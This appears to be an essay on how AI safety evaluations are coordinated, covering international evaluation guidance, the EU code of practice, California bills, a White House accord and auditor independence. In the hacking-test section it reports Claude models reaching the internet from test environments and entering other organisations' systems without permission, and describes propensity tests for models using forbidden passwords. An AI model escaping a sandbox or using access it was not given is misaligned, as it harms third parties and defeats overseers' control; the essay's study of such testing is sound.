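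In February the network listed eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and consider how a model behaves in other languages. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also lists what the members and their industry guests had not settled. They thought templates for test reports could be useful but did not agree on how flexible the templates should be. This gap is significant because a fixed template would be the closest thing to a results schema in the network's work.

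*Best Practice*, the July document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators who run automated tests written by others. Much of it deals with problems that came up in the joint exercises. It recommends checking AI graders against human graders on a sample of answers, trying a few questions before a full run, and reading the model's answers to find out why it failed. It also recommends keeping full logs and recording the model version, the provider that ran it, the exact version of the code and all the settings. Most public results lack some of these details.

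For comparability, the document sensibly recommends always using the same scoring rules and graders for every model, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Two institutes could therefore follow the guidance and still publish different scores for the same model, but a reader should be able to see why.

Some of the advice is hard to follow with existing tests. The suggested starting point is to explore with 2 to 5 tasks, improve prompts on 70–80% of the tasks, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The third joint exercise used only 40 tasks from the hacking benchmark Cybench, which would leave 8 to 12 for the final score. With ten tasks, each is worth 10 percentage points, and the standard error for a model that solves about half of them is roughly 16 points. Repeating each task many times doesn't make up for having so few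 different tasks. A footnote allows a smaller tuning share, but only when there are very many tasks.

The document also recommends using the exploratory tasks to check that a model performs about as well as its developer reported, in case a provider is running a faulty copy. This check is weak with only five tasks, because a model that can solve 70% of such tasks would solve two or fewer out of five about one time in six.

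### What the guidance leaves out

The July document excludes many of the tests that matter most for safety:

- tests of agents, although many of the same practices apply to them
- safeguard tests, in which evaluators try to get past a model's protections
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people compared with, for example, an internet search
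- assessments that need specialists to judge the model's work.

The guidance also leaves out how to build a new test and how to interpret the results. It therefore helps somewhat in finding out whether a model can cause harm, but not whether the model tends to do so.

The network had practical reasons for this choice. New evaluators will probably start with automated tests, and the document points to other publications on agents and uplift. But the lack of advice on interpreting results makes coordination harder. Two evaluators could follow every step and find that a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, yet disagree about whether to recommend holding the model back. The French institute has published separate advice that partly fills this gap. It recommends that evaluators first work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision.

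More guidance is on the way. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will pay particular attention to agents next. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on uplift studies, open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.)

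NIST has several other projects under way:

- ANSI's *NIST seeks comments on new AI evaluation framework* (2026) describes a draft method that organisations can use to build their own tests instead of relying on a standard one.
- PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. NIST warns against reading too much into the early results, because the programme starts with few datasets and tasks.
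- FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a new benchmark of chemical risks from the company Scale AI and the American institute, now called CAISSI.

So one agency is writing common practices, encouraging custom tests and helping to launch a new benchmark. These aims can be compatible, since different tests can share good methods. But the work will probably increase the number of tests, which would give evaluators even more reason to record results in a common way.

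The network cannot make anyone follow its guidance, and the July document contains no request for evaluators to state whether they did. The guidance shows that the institutes learned from the joint exercises, but not whether evaluators have changed how they test. In the case of the Principles for Digital Development, whether practice had changed remained unknown for ten years.

### Shared software

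Free software can make tests more alike without an enforced rule. The UK's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are evaluation harnesses that come with many public benchmarks. The network's guidance recommends such software because it reduces the risk of programming mistakes and makes results easier to repeat.

The guidance also recommends building tests from separate parts that evaluators can swap. For example, if the grading is separate from the questions, a second group can rerun the first group's test with a different grader and see how much the score changes. This is more informative than having each group write a whole test separately and then try to explain a ten-point gap between their scores.

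Nobody has to use either program. The guidance names both as examples without choosing between them, which probably made agreement easier. But the Every Eval Ever database has converters for only three harnesses, including Inspect but not Moonshot, so somebody would have to write another for Moonshot's logs.

Using the same software also does not guarantee comparable scores, because evaluators still choose settings such as temperature, which made a large difference to one model in the third joint exercise.

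### Binding rules in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the code, so the code has more force than the network's guidance.

The code's safety chapter has an appendix on model evaluations. As the network's guidance notes, it requires them to demonstrate three things:

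- Internal validity means that a result reflects the model and not a fault in the test. A task from the third joint exercise lacked this because it gave the wrong name for a file the model needed.
- External validity means that the result also holds in real conditions, outside the test.
- Reproducibility means that another team could repeat the test and get the same result.

These requirements cover the quality of a test but let the developer choose which test to run. Two companies could meet them with different hacking tests and produce scores that nobody can compare. The third requirement may still help a good deal, because a company can't make a test reproducible without recording the test's settings.

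California has mainly required disclosure. LAist's *Scared of artificial intelligence?* describes a state law, SB 53, that requires AI companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, written before the governor decided whether to sign the bill, reports that only companies making at least $500 million a year would have to comply. Anthropic supported the bill but would have preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations".

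An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by creating a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee the development of the most powerful models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

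A disclosure law is easier to pass than one that creates a regulator, and it lets outsiders see what a company plans to do about a risk. It does much less to make companies' tests comparable. If a law requires each company to describe its own approach, the descriptions may all be accurate, but the tests will still differ at every layer, from the measure to the threshold for action.

### The White House accord

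The American government has asked companies to bring in outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of checks:

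1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also make sure that models do not get into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
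4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text says governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

It had no dates at first, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

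| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, which is a little odd. An auditor who starts in December could point out what the standards lack, but helping to write them would make the auditor less independent when judging them later. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The date of the board meeting is only a goal, since the companies "will aim to" hold it by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

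As of early December 2026, the accord has produced promises and deadlines but no audits. Compliance with it is still easier to check than compliance with the donors' 2018 principles, which had no deadlines. In February 2027, anyone will be able to ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, though it will be harder to tell whether the auditor was any good.

### Who may call themselves an auditor

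The accord does not define who is qualified to audit an AI company, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An auditor could agree to look at only a few controls and issue a favourable report, which customers might take as approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of auditors' work.

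Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited auditors. The argument is still sound. Suppose a company can privately ask five auditors for a preliminary opinion, and each independently has an 80% chance of noticing a serious problem. All five will notice it only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The rest of the time, the company can hire an auditor who missed it. Rules on qualifications would help only partly, because even good auditors miss things. Requiring companies to disclose every auditor they had approached would help more.

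Expertise is another difficulty. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from professional auditors, who know how to check a company's controls and the evidence for them. Neither group can automatically do the other's work. The AICPA and AIUC have started to offer a standard audit of a company's controls together with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

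The groups with the most technical experience have close ties to the industry. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. METR tested Claude Mythos 5 and investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee left to work at METR. Critics also object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement long concerned about dangerous AI.

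METR told Curi that it takes no money from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. These answers address the most direct conflicts of interest. The personal ties would be hard to avoid, since few people know how to test the most advanced models and many of those people have worked at the companies that make them. Alternative evaluators, such as Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients, also have interests of their own. Booz Allen's head of AI told Curi that many evaluations leave out important measurements, such as how often models introduce security flaws into software.

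Evaluators' need for access to companies' models may be a bigger problem than their personal ties. In a comment on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a reader argues that critics should look at what evaluators decide rather than whom they know, and finds it more worrying that evaluators might fear losing access if they speak out. Evaluators with no personal ties would have the same fear. Speakers at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* wanted legal and technical protections for outside testers, known as safe harbours. These would address part of the problem, but protecting testers from lawsuits does not oblige a company to keep giving them access.

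A California bill, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors register with a state agency from January 2027 before carrying out certain audits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The agency would publish information about them, accept reports of misconduct, and keep each report for ten years after the auditor left the register. The text in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* also requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" suited to the system. That is reasonable in a field with such standards, but much of the guidance on AI safety tests is still in draft or leaves out the hardest tests. The register would therefore make auditors easier to hold responsible without making their results comparable.

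### One hacking test under three texts

The differences between these remedies are easiest to see with a single risk, such as a new model helping someone break into computer systems. An evaluator might hope that one test for this risk will satisfy the network's guidance, the EU code and the White House accord.

| | Network guidance | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can the model do a defined set of tasks? | Is the evaluation valid and reproducible? | Do the company's controls work? |
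| Method | Separate tasks for tuning and scoring, repeated attempts, and checks on the grader | Any method that meets these requirements | Left to the company and its auditor |
| Records | Full logs, versions and settings | Enough for another team to repeat the test | Reports to a board committee |
| Legal force | None | One way to comply with a binding law | None |

One set of tasks could largely satisfy all three. The evaluator could give the model 200 hacking tasks in a sealed test environment, first with the safeguards off and then with the safeguards and the company's monitoring on. If the model solved 120 tasks in the first run, this would show that it can solve about 60% of such tasks. The logs would serve both the guidance and the EU's reproducibility requirement. If the model solved only 12 in the second run, the controls would have prevented about 90% of the successes, which is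 the kind of evidence an auditor needs under the accord.

The guidance would give the evaluator limited help, however, because it leaves out safeguard tests and has little on agents, and a realistic hacking test needs both. The evaluator would also have to decide whether to allow internet access. The guidance recommends turning it off unless the test needs it, since models may search for the answers. But real attackers have the internet, so a test without it may have less external validity. Allowing access also brings risks. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission.

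The same test could not cover everything in the accord, because the controls are also supposed to prevent models from hacking when nobody has asked them to. A model that hacks on request may never do so otherwise, while a weaker one may take forbidden shortcuts whenever it can. To check for unrequested hacking, the evaluator would need a propensity test, such as an ordinary programming job that the model could finish faster by using a password it was not supposed to use. The network's guidance excludes such tests.

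None of the three texts sets a score above which a company must withhold a model, so a company could run one test for all three and still decide for itself what the result means.

On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a fourth text, a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which should be the best comparison. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a way to test the models' hacking abilities. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the government had not released the document, the measures it would use, or a start date. In September a White House official told Curi that the companies understood what the framework required. If so, it might coordinate the companies' tests, but other evaluators cannot design theirs to match a text they haven't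 seen.

### The case for a single standards body

A body with authority over tests could solve problems that guidance cannot. It could penalise developers that did not report their results in a common form, which would provide the enforcement needed in the isolation game. It could also choose the auditors, so that companies could not pick lenient ones, and arrange for several countries to accept the results of one test.

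The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses a bill to create a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. The state Senate had passed the bill by 31 votes to 7 before the committee's hearing on 1 July 2026.

The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating new regulators, according to an automated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The framework had not become law when AGORA collected the text in July. Replacing many state rules with one federal rule would reduce fragmentation, but removing the state rules without a federal testing requirement would mostly leave coordination to the companies.

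Coordination on AI safety evaluation has been poor so far. Under the accord, the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. But two weeks before the signing, a White House official complained to Curi that the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything". Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies could review each other's models, but this seems unlikely because each company would have to show a competitor an unreleased model.

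A public body might not be independent of the industry either. An earlier version of SB 813 relied on private organisations to review AI developers, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* notes that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of them. An organisation could therefore help write a rule and then earn money from it. This doesn't prove that the idea was bad, since people who want to do a job often have useful views on how to organise it. Private reviewers who depended on developers for business would also have a reason to be lenient.

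Large AI companies could influence a standards body less obviously, through their advice. The body would need this advice because they employ many of the people who understand the tests. The companies could recommend tests that they already run and that a smaller competitor could not afford. Desai also warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller firms. A standards body could limit this by matching its demands to the risk, so that a company with a small model would not have to pay for a month of expert hacking tests.

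### Secrecy and methods that go out of date

When an AI model is tested, both the developer and the evaluator have secrets to protect, which *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls the mutual privacy problem. A developer does not want outsiders to copy its model or learn how it works. An evaluator does not want the developer to see the test questions, because the developer could train its next model on them. If the evaluator sends the questions to the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read them all. The paper finds that current arrangements protect evaluators particularly poorly. It explores cryptography and special hardware, which could in principle let a test run without either side seeing the other's secrets.

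A trusted public body could hold both sets of secrets, but outsiders would then have to take its results on trust. The Canadian institute recommends a reasonable compromise, in which evaluators explain what a test is for and how it works but withhold dangerous details, such as questions about biological weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards. A body could publish the settings, the number of questions and the score without the questions themselves. Others could then check whether two results were comparable, but not whether the questions were good.

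Important AI companies have promised to let outside evaluators see their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the results useful. An evaluator who has full access but cannot publish any findings may help the company a great deal, but regulators elsewhere will learn very little. Demand for audits is growing despite these problems. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want to make them mandatory.

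Perhaps the best argument against putting particular tests into law is how quickly AI models change. NIST published its draft on automated benchmarks in January 2026, and by the end of the year Anthropic had released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The comment period for the uplift draft alone lasts 90 days. A benchmark can also stop being useful when all the leading models do well on it, and the network's guidance advises evaluators to check for this before choosing one. A law that named a benchmark could force companies to keep running it after it had stopped being useful.

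This objection is weaker against rules about records, which stay useful even as the tests change. A standards body could require evaluators to submit results to one place in a fixed format, much as Uganda's ministry did with health data. It could also review its list of recommended tests every few months. The network's guidance already lists most of what evaluators should record, but it does not specify a common file format or a database for the results.
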